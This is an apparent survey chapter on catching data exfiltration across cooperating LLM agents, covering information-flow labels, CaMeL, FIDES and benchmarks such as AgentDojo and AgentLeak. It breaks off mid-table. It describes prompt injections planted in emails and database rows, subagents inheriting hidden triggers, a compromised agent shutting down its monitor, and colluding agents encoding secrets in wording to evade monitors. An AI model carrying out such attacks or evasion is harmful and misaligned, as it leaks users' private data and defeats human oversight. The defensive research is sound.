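# Information flow tracking across cooperating LLM agents to catch distributed exfiltration

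## What a distributed leak is and how its detection is measured

Distributed exfiltration is the unauthorised release of private data by several AI agents whose individual steps look harmless. It can happen wherever an organisation splits a job among language models. For example, one model reads a confidential record, another rewrites it, and a third sends the result outside. Broadly, engineers can catch it either by following the data from agent to agent or by reading the record of what the agents did and judging whether it amounts to harm. Following the data is the older approach and goes back to computer security work in the 1970s. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes how recent defences adapt it to language models.

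### Agents, tools and handoffs

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts by calling tools, which are functions that the surrounding software provides, such as reading a file or sending an email. The model writes a request, and the software carries it out and adds the output to the text the model reads before choosing its next step. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something outside the agent. Work on data tracking makes a related distinction between a source, where private or untrusted data enters the system, and a sink, an action with an outside effect, such as sending an email.

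An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and gives the parts to other agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the research, starts several subagents that search in parallel, and combines what they return. A handoff is any transfer of instructions or data from one agent to another, by message, shared memory or file. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the term more narrowly, only for when a specialist agent takes over the conversation, not when a manager agent calls the specialist as a tool. Handoffs can carry more than the next agent needs. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes a default in which the receiving agent gets the entire conversation history unless the developer adds a filter.

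In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. This works because a language model processes everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's words. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fully prevented, and advises designers to limit what a system can do when an injection succeeds.

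### Ana, Ben and Delta

We use one example throughout. Delta, a supplier, emails Ana to ask how large next quarter's order will be. Ana tells an orchestrator to reply, and the orchestrator calls four agents.

| Agent | What it does | Why the step looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Records agent | Opens a sales file that only Ana and Ben may read | Ana may read the file, and the agent works for Ana |
| Inbox agent | Reads Delta's email | Ana asked for a reply to it |
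| Writer agent | Summarises the file and the email in a draft reply | It only handles text and contacts nobody outside |
| Mail agent | Sends the draft to Delta | Delta is waiting for an answer |

Suppose the draft mentions that the company sold 4,100 pumps last quarter and will therefore need about 4,500 sets of parts. The answer is polite and relevant, but it gives Delta a sales figure from a file that Delta is not allowed to read, and Delta can use that figure in the next price negotiation. Checking each agent separately would show only that the records agent was authorised to read the file and that the mail agent sent an ordinary business letter to a known contact. To detect the leak, somebody has to connect the file in the first row with the address in the last.

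Ana might be happy for Delta to have the figure, in which case the release is authorised and there is no leak. But asking for a reply does not in itself permit that disclosure, and the mail agent cannot tell from its instructions whether Ana permits it.

This version of the leak involves no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a similar case, in which an assistant answering a batch of emails nearly passes one colleague's sales preview to another who should not see it yet. The remedy is a rule that text drawn from two emails may go only to people allowed to read both.

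An attacker, either Delta or someone who has broken into Delta's account, could make this worse by including a line in the email asking for the latest sales figures in the reply. The inbox agent passes the line along, and by the time it reaches the writer agent it may look like part of Ana's request. Something similar has happened in a commercial product, ServiceNow's Now Assist. A researcher at AppOmni, which sells monitoring for such systems, got a harmless-looking agent to recruit more powerful agents, which could then email the contents of other records to an outside address.

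*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) calls a case prompt-local when one agent can see the dangerous link between source and sink, and cross-agent when the link becomes visible only after someone combines the messages and actions. Ana's leak is cross-agent, although a single file contains her whole secret. In the scenarios of *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), no agent holds the secret, and an adversary infers it by combining several agents' answers.

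### Where did the data come from, and does the run look harmful?

A defence can be designed to answer either of these questions about Ana's run. Three families of methods deal with the origin of the data, and a fourth deals with the apparent harm.

Taint tracking attaches a label to data at its source and copies the label to anything the agents derive from that data. Before the mail agent sends the draft, a program compares the draft's label with the address and finds that Delta is not an allowed reader.

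Capability designs label each value with where it came from and who may read it, and they let only trusted input determine which tool calls can occur. In CaMeL, one such design, one model writes the plan without seeing any untrusted content, while a separate model with no tools processes the emails and files. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to several agents.

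A provenance graph maps a run, using edges to show where each piece of data came from. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) makes the user's prompt and every tool call a node, and draws an arrow wherever one call supplied a value to another. An investigator can then start at the email to Delta and trace the data back to the sales file.

Semantic trace classification gives the recorded messages and actions to a judge, usually another language model, which uses their meaning to classify the run as harmful or harmless. The judge might flag a run that sends internal sales figures to a supplier, even if nobody labelled the file.

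The two questions can have different answers. If the same draft goes to Ben, the private data has travelled just as far, but the release is fine. If an agent sends a hundred abusive emails that contain no private data, a confidentiality check will pass them, while a judge of meaning should object. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an alarm about unsafe behaviour does not by itself identify the source and the sink, which an engineer needs to know to repair the system. But checking only origin can mislead too, because a rule that fires whenever a web page feeds into a report will also fire on honest research.

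### Stopping an action and finding it afterwards

Prevention happens before an action and detection after it. The choice between them is separate from the choice of method. Microsoft runs a policy program before every tool call to allow the call, block it or ask a person. A language-model judge can also run at that point. In the tests in *StepGuard* (2026), a guard model examines each step before the tool runs.

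A judge that looks at one step at a time has difficulty with Ana's case because each step is acceptable on its own. SafeFlow, a system by Dai and colleagues, lets reversible steps proceed but holds back irreversible ones, such as an email to an outsider, until it has checked the whole chain that led to them. SafeFlow added an average of 8.8 seconds and 3.7 model calls to each harmful workflow, which seems tolerable for a letter to a supplier but less so for a live conversation.

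Detection after the event can establish what Delta now has and which handoff let the figure through, but it cannot recall the email. NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues' system, works this way, analyzing the complete log of a finished run. Since nobody is waiting for the result, it can use slow tests, such as checking whether the agent would have acted the same way without the suspect content. David C gives a further reason to keep good logs, which is that attackers usually need several attempts, and failed tool calls may expose the early ones.

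### The measures

Suppose a company tests a defence on 200 runs of jobs like Ana's. In 100 of them, a tester has planted an instruction to send private data out. The other 100 are ordinary. The agents ignore the planted instruction in 60 runs and start to leak data in the other 40. The defence stops 30 of those leaks. It also stops 5 of the ordinary runs by mistake, and the agents finish 85 of the 100 ordinary jobs correctly.

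| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attacked runs in which the attacker's goal comes about | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| Recall | Real leaks that the defence catches | 30 of 40, or 75% |
| False-positive rate | Harmless runs that the defence wrongly flags | 5 of 100, or 5% |
| Task success | Ordinary jobs that the agents complete | 85 of 100, or 85% |

Attack success rate depends on both the defence and the model. If next year's model ignores 90 of the planted instructions, the rate falls to 2.5% with the same defence and recall. The measure also does not apply to Ana's accidental leak, which had no attacker. For such cases testers can use a leakage rate, which *AgentLeak* (2026) defines by whether at least one sensitive field got out in a scenario.

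A defence that blocks everything has perfect recall but is useless, so security should be reported together with task success. Dai and colleagues combine the two measures by pairing each harmful task with a similar harmless one. The system succeeds on a pair only if it completes the harmless task and blocks the harm in the other. On one of their four test sets, the undefended agents completed 96.5% of harmless tasks but succeeded on only 27.2% of the pairs. With SafeFlow, the agents completed 92.4% of harmless tasks and succeeded on 81.5% of the pairs.

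Precision also depends on how rare leaks are. In the imaginary test, 30 of the 35 alarms are real, a precision of 86%. If the same defence monitors 10,000 runs of which 40 leak, it still catches 30 leaks but also stops about 500 harmless runs. Only about one alarm in 18 is then real, although recall and the false-positive rate have not changed. NeuroTaint reports a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935 on its own 400 scenarios. These results need the same caution, since the precision depends on how many of the scenarios contain a real flow.

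Many classifiers produce a score instead of a yes or no, so their recall and false-positive rate depend on where the operator sets the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. If two harmful runs score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless runs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average and perfect separation gives 1. A classifier with a good AUROC can still have poor recall at the very low false-positive rates that a busy office would accept.

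### AgentDojo

Many of the results in this field come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents against prompt injection in four simulated workplaces: an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. Each has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. A security case pairs a user task with an injection task from the same workplace. Every possible pair is included, so the bank's 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks make 144 cases. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. Version 1.2.1, which *SecOPD* (2026) uses, has 949 cases, and the whole increase is in the office workspace. Scores from different versions are therefore not directly comparable.

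The benchmark reports three numbers. Benign utility is the rate of task success without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. Targeted attack success rate is the share of those cases in which the attacker's goal is met. Ordinary code scores each case, mostly by inspecting the state of the simulated workplace afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model for scoring because an injection that fools the agent might also fool that model.

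They found early on that a simple defence, in which the model picks the tools it needs before it reads anything untrusted, cut attack success against GPT-4o to 7.5%. The defence cannot help when the tools needed for the task are also enough for the attack, which was true of 17% of the cases. Ana's request has this problem because answering Delta requires the same email tool that leaks the figure.

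AgentDojo is now easy in some respects. Its average task takes only about three steps, according to *AgentDyn* (2026). In the tests reported in *AutoDojo* (2026), the standard fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. Adding a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate to zero but also lowered benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks adapted to the filter raised the success rate to 8.2%, so a score of zero against a fixed attack is weak evidence for a defence.

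The original benchmark also tests one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended it to hierarchies of agents and called the extension MultiAgentDojo. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately. However, the same researchers built an attack that succeeds even when each agent runs CaMeL separately, by exploiting a handoff where one agent's untrusted data becomes the next agent's instructions.

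## Listing the sources, sinks and channels between agents

To avoid unprotected handoffs like the one that defeated CaMeL, a defender first lists every source and sink, and every channel that can carry data between agents.

1. List the agents and the tools that each can call, and mark each tool that is a source, a sink or both. A web search is both, because the query goes out and a stranger's page comes in.
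2. For each source, write down who may read the data and who can add to it. Only Ana and Ben may read the sales file, but anyone who knows Ana's address can put text in the inbox.
3. For each pair of agents, list every way that text can get from one to the other, including shared memory, files and whatever a newly created agent receives at the start.
4. For each channel, write down who can read it and whether the log records the reader.
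5. Put recognisable fake data in each source, run the system, and search every channel for it. If it turns up somewhere unexpected, the list is incomplete. If it doesn't turn up, that proves little, since a model may have put it in other words.

*AgentLeak*, a benchmark by El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, divides the channels into seven.

| Channel | In Ana's run | Who might read it |
|---|---|---|
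| Final output | A note telling Ana that the reply has gone | Ana |
| Messages between agents | The sales figures, on their way to the writer agent | The receiving agent |
| Tool arguments | The draft and Delta's address, which the mail agent gives to the email tool | Delta and the email provider |
| Tool results | The contents of the sales file | The agent that called the tool |
| Shared memory | Notes about the task | Any agent that uses the memory, now or later |
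| Logs | The agents' reasoning and tool calls | Engineers and any outside logging service |
| Files | A saved copy of the draft | Anyone with access to the folder |

Ana's leak leaves through a tool argument. An auditor who read only the final output would see a confirmation that the reply had gone.

In some systems, agents also share a KV cache, the numerical state that a model builds up as it reads. This channel contains no text, so searching the agents' messages for a sales figure would not detect a leak through it. *LCGuard* (2026) measures how well an observer can reconstruct private inputs from the cache, and reports high leakage when agents share it without protection.

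### Leakage by channel

*AgentLeak* contains 1,000 scenarios, divided equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each gives the agents a store of typically 29 private fields, and the task needs about three of them. Any other field that appears in a channel counts as a leak. The detection software first looks for planted markers and standard formats such as card numbers, and then a language model checks whether the text reveals a private field in different words. On a test set, searching for markers and formats alone found 18% of the leaks, and the whole procedure found 93%.

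The researchers ran the scenarios on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, and obtained 4,979 usable pairs of runs. The single agent leaked private data into its final output in 43.2% of runs. With two agents, this fell to 27.2%, but data also leaked into shared memory in 46.7% of runs and into messages in 68.8%. The share of runs with a leak in at least one of the three channels therefore rose to 68.9%. Every run that leaked into memory also leaked into a message or the output.

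There is less evidence on the other four channels. In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents passed private data to tools in 62% to 86% of cases, and logs generally leaked it more often. The only evidence for tool results and files is a demonstration on a deliberately flawed application, which gives no useful leak rate.

In 2,076 of the 4,979 runs, messages or memory leaked while the final output was clean. El Yagoubi and colleagues write that an audit of final outputs therefore misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs. About 3,430 runs leaked somewhere, so the audit would miss roughly 60% of the runs with a leak. The last column below gives this percentage for each model.

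| Model | Output leaks | Only messages or memory leak | Share of leaking runs that an output audit misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 24.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 59.6% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 41.3% | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 48.7% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 34.2% | 45% |

The audit works worst for the model whose output leaks least. Messages between agents leaked more often than outputs for all five models, though these models are old and current ones may leak much less.

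The figures measure oversharing and do not show that an outsider obtained anything. If the records agent sends the writer agent the whole sales file, *AgentLeak* counts a leak even if the letter to Delta is harmless. *AgentLeak* gives two reasons for this strict definition: under data-protection law, organisations should share no more than a task requires, and surplus data in messages and memory is available to any later attacker. A company that trusts its own agents and secures its logs might reasonably use a looser definition.

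*AgentLeak* made these measurements only on pairs of agents. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) ran 485 of the *AgentLeak* scenarios with up to ten agents, organized under one coordinator, in a hierarchy, or so that every agent could message every other. The share of scenarios with a leak somewhere stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. But private data reached the added agents in 34% to 52% of scenarios, most often in the hierarchy. A team that adds an agent therefore needs to redo the inventory, even if the overall leakage rate looks stable.

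Listing the readers also allows more selective filtering. In *AgentLeak*, a filter on the final output cut leakage in that output from 48% to 1% but left leakage through internal channels at 31%. A prototype that hid private fields in messages and memory cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that first checks whether the recipient is allowed to have a private value. It preserved 94.1% of the permitted disclosures, compared with 20.5% for a filter that hid every private value it recognised. Both filters still let through nearly 30% of the forbidden disclosures, mostly because the detector failed to recognise the private value.

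### When the database already checks permissions

A company may still need most of this work even if its database has access controls, as in the system that Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested in *OMNI-LEAK*. An orchestrator directs a database agent, which turns questions into queries, and a notification agent, which sends emails. The database has a public table of employees and a private one with their social security numbers. When an ordinary employee uses the system, the database agent cannot read the private table or even learn that it exists. When a privileged employee uses it, the agent can read both tables.

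The attacker has no privileges but can add text to the public table, perhaps by filing a complaint that the company stores there. The text does nothing until a privileged employee asks a harmless question that leads the database agent to read it. In the successful attacks, the agents then fetched the private numbers and emailed them to the attacker. The access control worked as intended, in that it confirmed the employee was allowed to read the numbers, but it did not restrict where the numbers went next.

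The researchers tested five models, with 3,000 attacked runs each. GPT-4.1-mini leaked in about one run in 4 to 9, Gemini 2.5 Flash in one in 9 to 20, and GPT-4.1 in one in 17 to 56. These ranges cover databases of different sizes and attackers who did or did not know the database's layout. Knowing the layout helped the attacker only a little, and database size made no consistent difference. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked, and o4-mini leaked once. Naik and colleagues calculate that even at one success in 500, a company of 100 people could lose its data within five days.

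Claude Sonnet 4 did fail in a variant without the notification agent, where the attacker tried to get the private numbers copied into the public table. It leaked them in about one run in 78 with the smallest database and about one in 500 with the largest. Naik and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the model wary of suspicious email addresses in particular, though they did not test this. Writing to a table that more people can read therefore belongs in the inventory as a sink, even though nothing leaves the company at that moment.

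### What a subagent inherits

When an orchestrator creates agents during a run, whatever it copies into them is also a channel. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, distinguish agents that receive all of their parent's memory, a selected part of it, or none. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, they found that a new agent could receive the parent's entire chat history, its tool settings and, as a fallback, its login credentials. By default, the new agent could also use nearly every tool, including the command line.

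In one experiment, researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history. The subagent also read out the file when a message contained the word, although nobody had mentioned the file to it. All of the paper's attacks also worked with models from five other companies, which suggests that the weakness lies in the framework.

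If the orchestrator created Ana's writer agent in this way, the writer would start with everything the orchestrator had seen of the sales file and of Ana's other correspondence. It would also inherit any instruction that Delta had planted, and would pass it on to every agent it created by full copying. The copy also doesn't update, so if Ana notices the planted line and tells the orchestrator to ignore it, a writer already at work still has the old version. Cai, Zhang and Hei propose a shared log of withdrawn items that each agent checks before it acts. They note that the check is more reliable if the framework performs it, since a model may skip it.

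As a narrower alternative to full copying, they propose dividing the parent's memory into segments, each with a sensitivity level, and giving the child only what its role requires. For a parent *a* and a child *b*,

memory(*b*) = { *s* in memory(*a*) : level(*s*) ≤ clearance(role of *b*) }.

The writer agent might then receive Delta's question and the estimate of 4,500 sets of parts, but no sales figures. Somebody would still have to approve sharing the estimate with Delta, because it derives from the sales file. The method also relies on correct levels for each segment, and Cai, Zhang and Hei leave assigning them to future work.

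Frameworks differ in what they pass from one agent to another. OpenAI's passes on the whole conversation by default, while a subagent in Anthropic's Agent SDK starts with a fresh one unless it is a fork. The built-in subagents in Anthropic's Claude Code still inherit the parent's permission rules, although most have fewer tools. Two open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, start each subagent from a prompt written for its role. Cai, Zhang and Hei consider this safer than full copying but point out that it is only a convention, which a later version could abandon.

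### Finding paths in the source code

A program can extract much of the inventory from the application's source code before anyone runs the system. Ordinary code analysis can miss channels between agents because it follows function calls and variables. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that can search the web and hand over to a second agent that can send email. The developer lists the handoff as a setting and the framework carries it out at run time, so no line of the program calls the second agent from the first. The two agents also share a stored conversation, which is another path that the function calls do not show.

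AgentFlow recognises the conventions of five agent frameworks and draws a graph of which agents can use which tools, memories and other agents. In 5,399 real programs, it found 238 cases where untrusted text in a prompt could influence a powerful tool. Since nobody can tell from the code what a model will decide to do, the graph shows every path the program permits, including ones that may never occur.

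*Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (Shukla, Bellov and colleagues, 2026) uses such a scan to repair applications before deployment. Its pipeline works on CrewAI and LangGraph, two frameworks for building multi-agent systems. A parser finds the agents, their tools and their memory operations, and marks the tools that can send data out. A language model then lists the paths from sensitive sources to sinks, treating every step downstream of a sensitive source as sensitive. The pipeline ranks the results by the severity of the final operation, the sensitivity of the data and how much a user can influence the input.

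For Ana's system, a high-ranking path would run from the sales file through the records, writer and mail agents to the email tool. The pipeline could patch this path by limiting what the records agent returns or which addresses the mail agent may use. A testing stage then attacks the patched application, checks that ordinary tasks still work, and sends any failures back for repair, for up to ten rounds.

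The researchers tried this on five applications. The most successful attacks on all of them used urgency or high stakes to pressure the agent.

| Application | Success of pressure attacks before | After | Ordinary tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email responder | 34.7% | 0% | 100% |
| HR assistant | 51.0% | 0% | 76.9% |
| Candidate hiring | 26.7% | 0% | 97.1% |
| Trip planner | 44.7% | 0% | 100% |
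| Network monitoring | 58.4% | 7.4% | 91.0% |

All five had completed every ordinary task before the repairs, so the HR assistant lost nearly a quarter of its usefulness. Shukla and colleagues report that the network monitor reduced leakage by 91%, a figure they get by adding up the success rates of different kinds of attack. On pressure attacks alone, the reduction is 87%. The zeros also warrant some caution because the evaluation used the same four kinds of attack that the pipeline's repairs targeted. An attacker who alters a message between agents but keeps its expected format can still get past the checks.

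In one comparison, they tested the value of the inventory by removing the scan and applying the same kinds of repair everywhere. Attacks then succeeded in 17.6% to 36.8% of cases, depending on the application, and all five applications completed fewer ordinary tasks than with the scan.

Still, a path in the code shows only a possible vulnerability. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) scanned 67 repositories of agent software and found 23,866 sensitive operations, such as running a command or opening a network connection. The scan could connect only 41% of them to a source. Separately, Cui reproduced 22 suspicious behaviours by running the software. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting disclosure, and safeguards held in the other 20.

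*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) notes that some of the necessary facts are not in the code. A scan of Ana's system would find a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email, but it would probably not reveal that only Ana and Ben may read this file. The second step of the inventory therefore needs somebody who knows the business.

### Four threat models

Defenders need to observe different things depending on how a leak happens. In accidental oversharing, an agent passes on too much without any attack on the system. This seems to account for most of the leakage *AgentLeak* measured, since messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack and in 66.3% of runs with a strong one. A smaller test of four frameworks without attacks found rates of only 28% to 35%. *AgentLeak* attributes that difference to attacks, but its main results contradict this explanation.

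To catch oversharing, the defender must know what each transfer contains, who receives it, and whether that recipient is allowed to have it. The recipient's identity is often missing. In the traces that Ogundoyin and Ikram studied, only messages and memory reads identified the recipient. For tool arguments, files and logs, the defender has to rely on the inventory's list of readers.

With injected outside content, the attacker controls only something the agents read, such as Delta's email or a row in a public table. The defender must be able to see where each piece of text came from and which actions followed it, and should keep the original text as well as the agent's account of it. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the attacks tested by Naik and colleagues when it ran every agent, but when it orchestrated agents that ran on GPT-4.1-mini, the system leaked in between one in 16 and one in 6 runs.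 The weaker model had rephrased the planted instruction, and the orchestrator did not detect it in the new wording. Naik and colleagues recommend a monitor before and after every exchange between agents.

A compromised agent is harder to monitor because its own reports may be false. The defender therefore needs records from the software that delivers the messages and runs the tools, stored where the agent cannot change them. These records should include what each new agent inherited, and which agent created or stopped which. Cai, Zhang and Hei study how far the damage can spread once an attacker has taken over one agent. In one of their tests, a subagent shut down another subagent just because it received a message with that instruction. A compromised agent could do the same to an agent assigned to monitor it.

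Finally, two or more agents may cooperate in the leak. The records agent could hide a sales figure in its choice of words, and the mail agent could pass the wording on to an outsider who knows the code. Each message might look clean even to someone who knew the figure and searched for it. The defender therefore needs to examine all the agents' records together, including their choices and the order of their actions, and even this may not be enough. The defender needs the same joint view to protect facts that become sensitive only in combination, which agents can leak without intending to.

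There is little direct evidence about deliberate cooperation. Ogundoyin and Ikram excluded it from their main experiments. In a separate test, they combined what the two agents in each of 172,949 pairs had seen, and found no case in which the combined views revealed a private value that neither view contained alone. But those agents were doing ordinary work and had no reason to hide anything from a monitor.

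## Labelling data and combining the labels

The inventory records who may read each source and who can add to it. Information flow control (IFC) turns these facts into the labels that taint tracking uses. An agent's output usually draws on several inputs, so the system also needs a rule for combining labels. Current systems use the rule from Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*.

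### Denning's lattice

Denning puts every piece of data into a security class and writes *A* → *B* when data in class *A* may flow into class *B*. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that breaks this relation. The class of a result computed from two inputs is their join, now usually written *A* ⊔ *B*. It has two properties:

- *A* → *A* ⊔ *B* and *B* → *A* ⊔ *B*, so the result is at least as restricted as each input.
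- If *A* → *C* and *B* → *C*, then *A* ⊔ *B* → *C*. Wherever both inputs may go, the result may go too.

These properties make the join the least restrictive class that still enforces the restrictions on both inputs. A finite set of classes with such a join and a lowest class for public data forms a lattice. Denning argues that any other rule would be inconsistent. For example, if a program could store *a* + *b* somewhere but not *a* alone, it could get around the ban by setting *b* to zero.

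The relation is also transitive, so if *A* → *B* and *B* → *C*, then *A* → *C*. A sequence of operations is therefore secure whenever each operation is secure by itself. This makes labels useful for catching distributed exfiltration. If the labels are right and follow the data through every handoff, a program can check one step at a time, because the labels already reflect the earlier steps.

In Ana's case, the classes are sets of readers. Data with readers *S* may go to recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*, meaning that every recipient is already an allowed reader. The join of two sets of readers is their intersection, since only people who may read both inputs may read the result. Only Ana and Ben may read the sales file, and only Ana and Delta may read Delta's email, so the label of the draft is

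{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ana, Delta} = {Ana}.

Delta is not in this set, so the program blocks the email. Now suppose the writer agent uses a price list that Ana, Ben and Delta may all read, instead of the sales file. The label becomes

{Ana, Ben, Delta} ∩ {Ana, Delta} = {Ana, Delta},

and the reply may go.

The rule ignores wording, so it would block the first draft even if the writer agent had read the sales file and then written only "Thank you, we will answer next week". It would also stop Ana's agents from sending the draft to Ben, who is allowed to read the sales file but did not receive Delta's email. Ana probably wouldn't mind Ben seeing it, but the labels don't record that.

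### Noninterference

A rule for combining labels does not define what it means for no information to leak. Purdue University's lecture slides *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* make this criticism of the older Bell–LaPadula model, which describes access controls that prevent illegal flows but does not define the absence of an illegal flow. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer supplied a definition in 1982, called noninterference. SRI, the institute where researchers developed the theory, explains that one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second sees afterwards.

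Imagine two runs of Ana's system that differ only in the sales file, which gives 4,100 pumps in one and 3,000 in the other. If the file does not interfere with Delta, Delta sees exactly the same thing in both runs. A reply that left out the 4,100 but still estimated 4,500 sets of parts would fail this test, because the estimate would change with the sales.

Formally, let *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂ mean that two states of the data agree on everything the observer may see. A deterministic system *P* satisfies noninterference if, for all *d*₁ and *d*₂,

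*d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂ implies *P*(*d*₁) =ₗ *P*(*d*₂).

The output of language models is partly random, so *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agent programs, uses a probabilistic version of the guarantee.

Noninterference is strict because it rules out two kinds of flow that Denning distinguishes. In an explicit flow, an operation transfers the data, or something computed from it, to the output. In an implicit flow, the data determines whether an operation happens at all. If an agent emails Delta only when sales exceed 4,000, the presence or absence of an email reveals whether sales passed that threshold, regardless of what the email contains.

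### Adding an integrity label

The set of readers does not record whether a line that Delta planted in the email has influenced the draft, so the system adds an integrity label. In its simplest form, this label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from an untrusted input is untrusted. A fuller version lists everyone who could have contributed to the data, and labels are joined by taking the union of their lists.

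*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two rules that a program can check before a tool call. Under the confidentiality rule, every recipient must be allowed to read the data being sent. Under the trust rule, the call and all its arguments must come only from trusted data.

| Email to Delta | Allowed readers | Integrity | Confidentiality rule | Trust rule |
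|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply that draws on the sales file and Delta's email | Ana | Untrusted | Fails | Fails |
| Reply that draws on the price list and Delta's email | Ana, Delta | Untrusted | Passes | Fails |
| Sales figure that Ana tells the agent to send, before it reads any email | Ana, Ben | Trusted | Fails | Passes |

A system that enforces both rules blocks all three emails, so it could never answer a supplier without help. A system that requires an email to satisfy only one of the rules blocks only the first. This more lenient policy is a form of robust declassification, which lets data reach new readers only when untrusted content did not influence the decision to release it. Ana can still choose to share the figure with Delta, but Delta cannot cause its release by writing to her.

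Microsoft gives a sample policy of this kind for posting messages to a group chat. It allows the post if the agent has read only trusted data, or if everyone in the chat may read the message. Otherwise, the system asks a person for approval and lists who would gain access.

Robust declassification protects against attackers better than against mistakes. Costa and colleagues assume that a release from a trusted context is intentional, but they note that models make errors even when all their data is trusted. If Ana asked for a short update to Delta and the model added the sales figure without being asked, the policy would allow the release.

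### How FIDES works

Costa and colleagues built these ideas into FIDES, a planner. A planner is the program that controls what a model reads and carries out the tool calls it requests. The simplest planner with labels keeps one context label for the whole conversation and joins each new message's label to it. After the agent reads Delta's email, everything it does is labelled untrusted, including work unrelated to Delta. FIDES is designed to keep restricted data out of the conversation so that the context label stays low.

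Suppose a single FIDES agent handles Ana's request.

1. The conversation starts with Ana's request, which FIDES treats as trusted and public. This sets the context label.
2. The agent opens the inbox. The tool returns Delta's email with labels, which can differ from field to field. The sender's address might be trusted because the mail server has authenticated it, while the body is untrusted.
3. FIDES compares each field's label with the context label. The body is more restricted, so FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It does the same with the sales file, and the context label does not change.
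4. The model asks a second, isolated model to draft a reply from the two variables. The isolated model has no tools, so an instruction in the email cannot make it send anything. FIDES puts the draft in a new variable with the joined label: untrusted, and readable only by Ana.
5. The model calls the email tool and gives the variable's name as the message. FIDES fills in the text and checks the labels against the policy before the tool runs.

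Hiding an email's contents from the planner works when the tool calls don't depend on them. But sometimes the planner needs to know the contents to choose the next step, such as when it should add a meeting to the calendar only if the email asks for one. The planner can reveal a variable to itself, but this raises the context label. FIDES therefore lets the planner restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options, and records this restriction in the label. A policy can then allow a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email to influence an action, since one bit is too little to hold a planted instruction.

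Yes-or-no answers are less safe for confidential data because the planner can combine them. Thirteen are enough to identify any sales figure from 0 to 8,191. The join of two yes-or-no labels is another yes-or-no label, so the label does not show how many answers the planner has already seen.

Unlike CaMeL, which fixes a plan in advance, FIDES chooses one action at a time, and data can influence the choice. Its formal guarantee is therefore weaker than noninterference. Costa and colleagues show that their label checks can enforce explicit secrecy. Let *g* be the combined effect, on the stored data, of the particular tool calls that the agent made. Explicit secrecy requires that

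*d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂ implies *g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂).

The definition holds the sequence of calls fixed, so it ignores anything an observer could learn from the agent's choice of that sequence. Costa and colleagues think full noninterference would be too restrictive for agents. In practice, it would prevent an agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects once it had read something confidential.

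### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against a basic agent with no policy, 152 injections succeeded. Hiding data in variables reduced this to 21, and adding the policy reduced it to zero. These counts exclude cases the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with the policy, all in the Slack workplace. The researchers also excluded attacks that only changed the text of an answer, such as an injected recommendation to visit a particular place, because FIDES does not try to prevent them.

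The basic agent also reached zero with one context label and the same policy. The variables instead improve task success, which the table shows for OpenAI's o1, the stronger of the two models tested. The last column is the plain average of the other four.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% | 84.0% |
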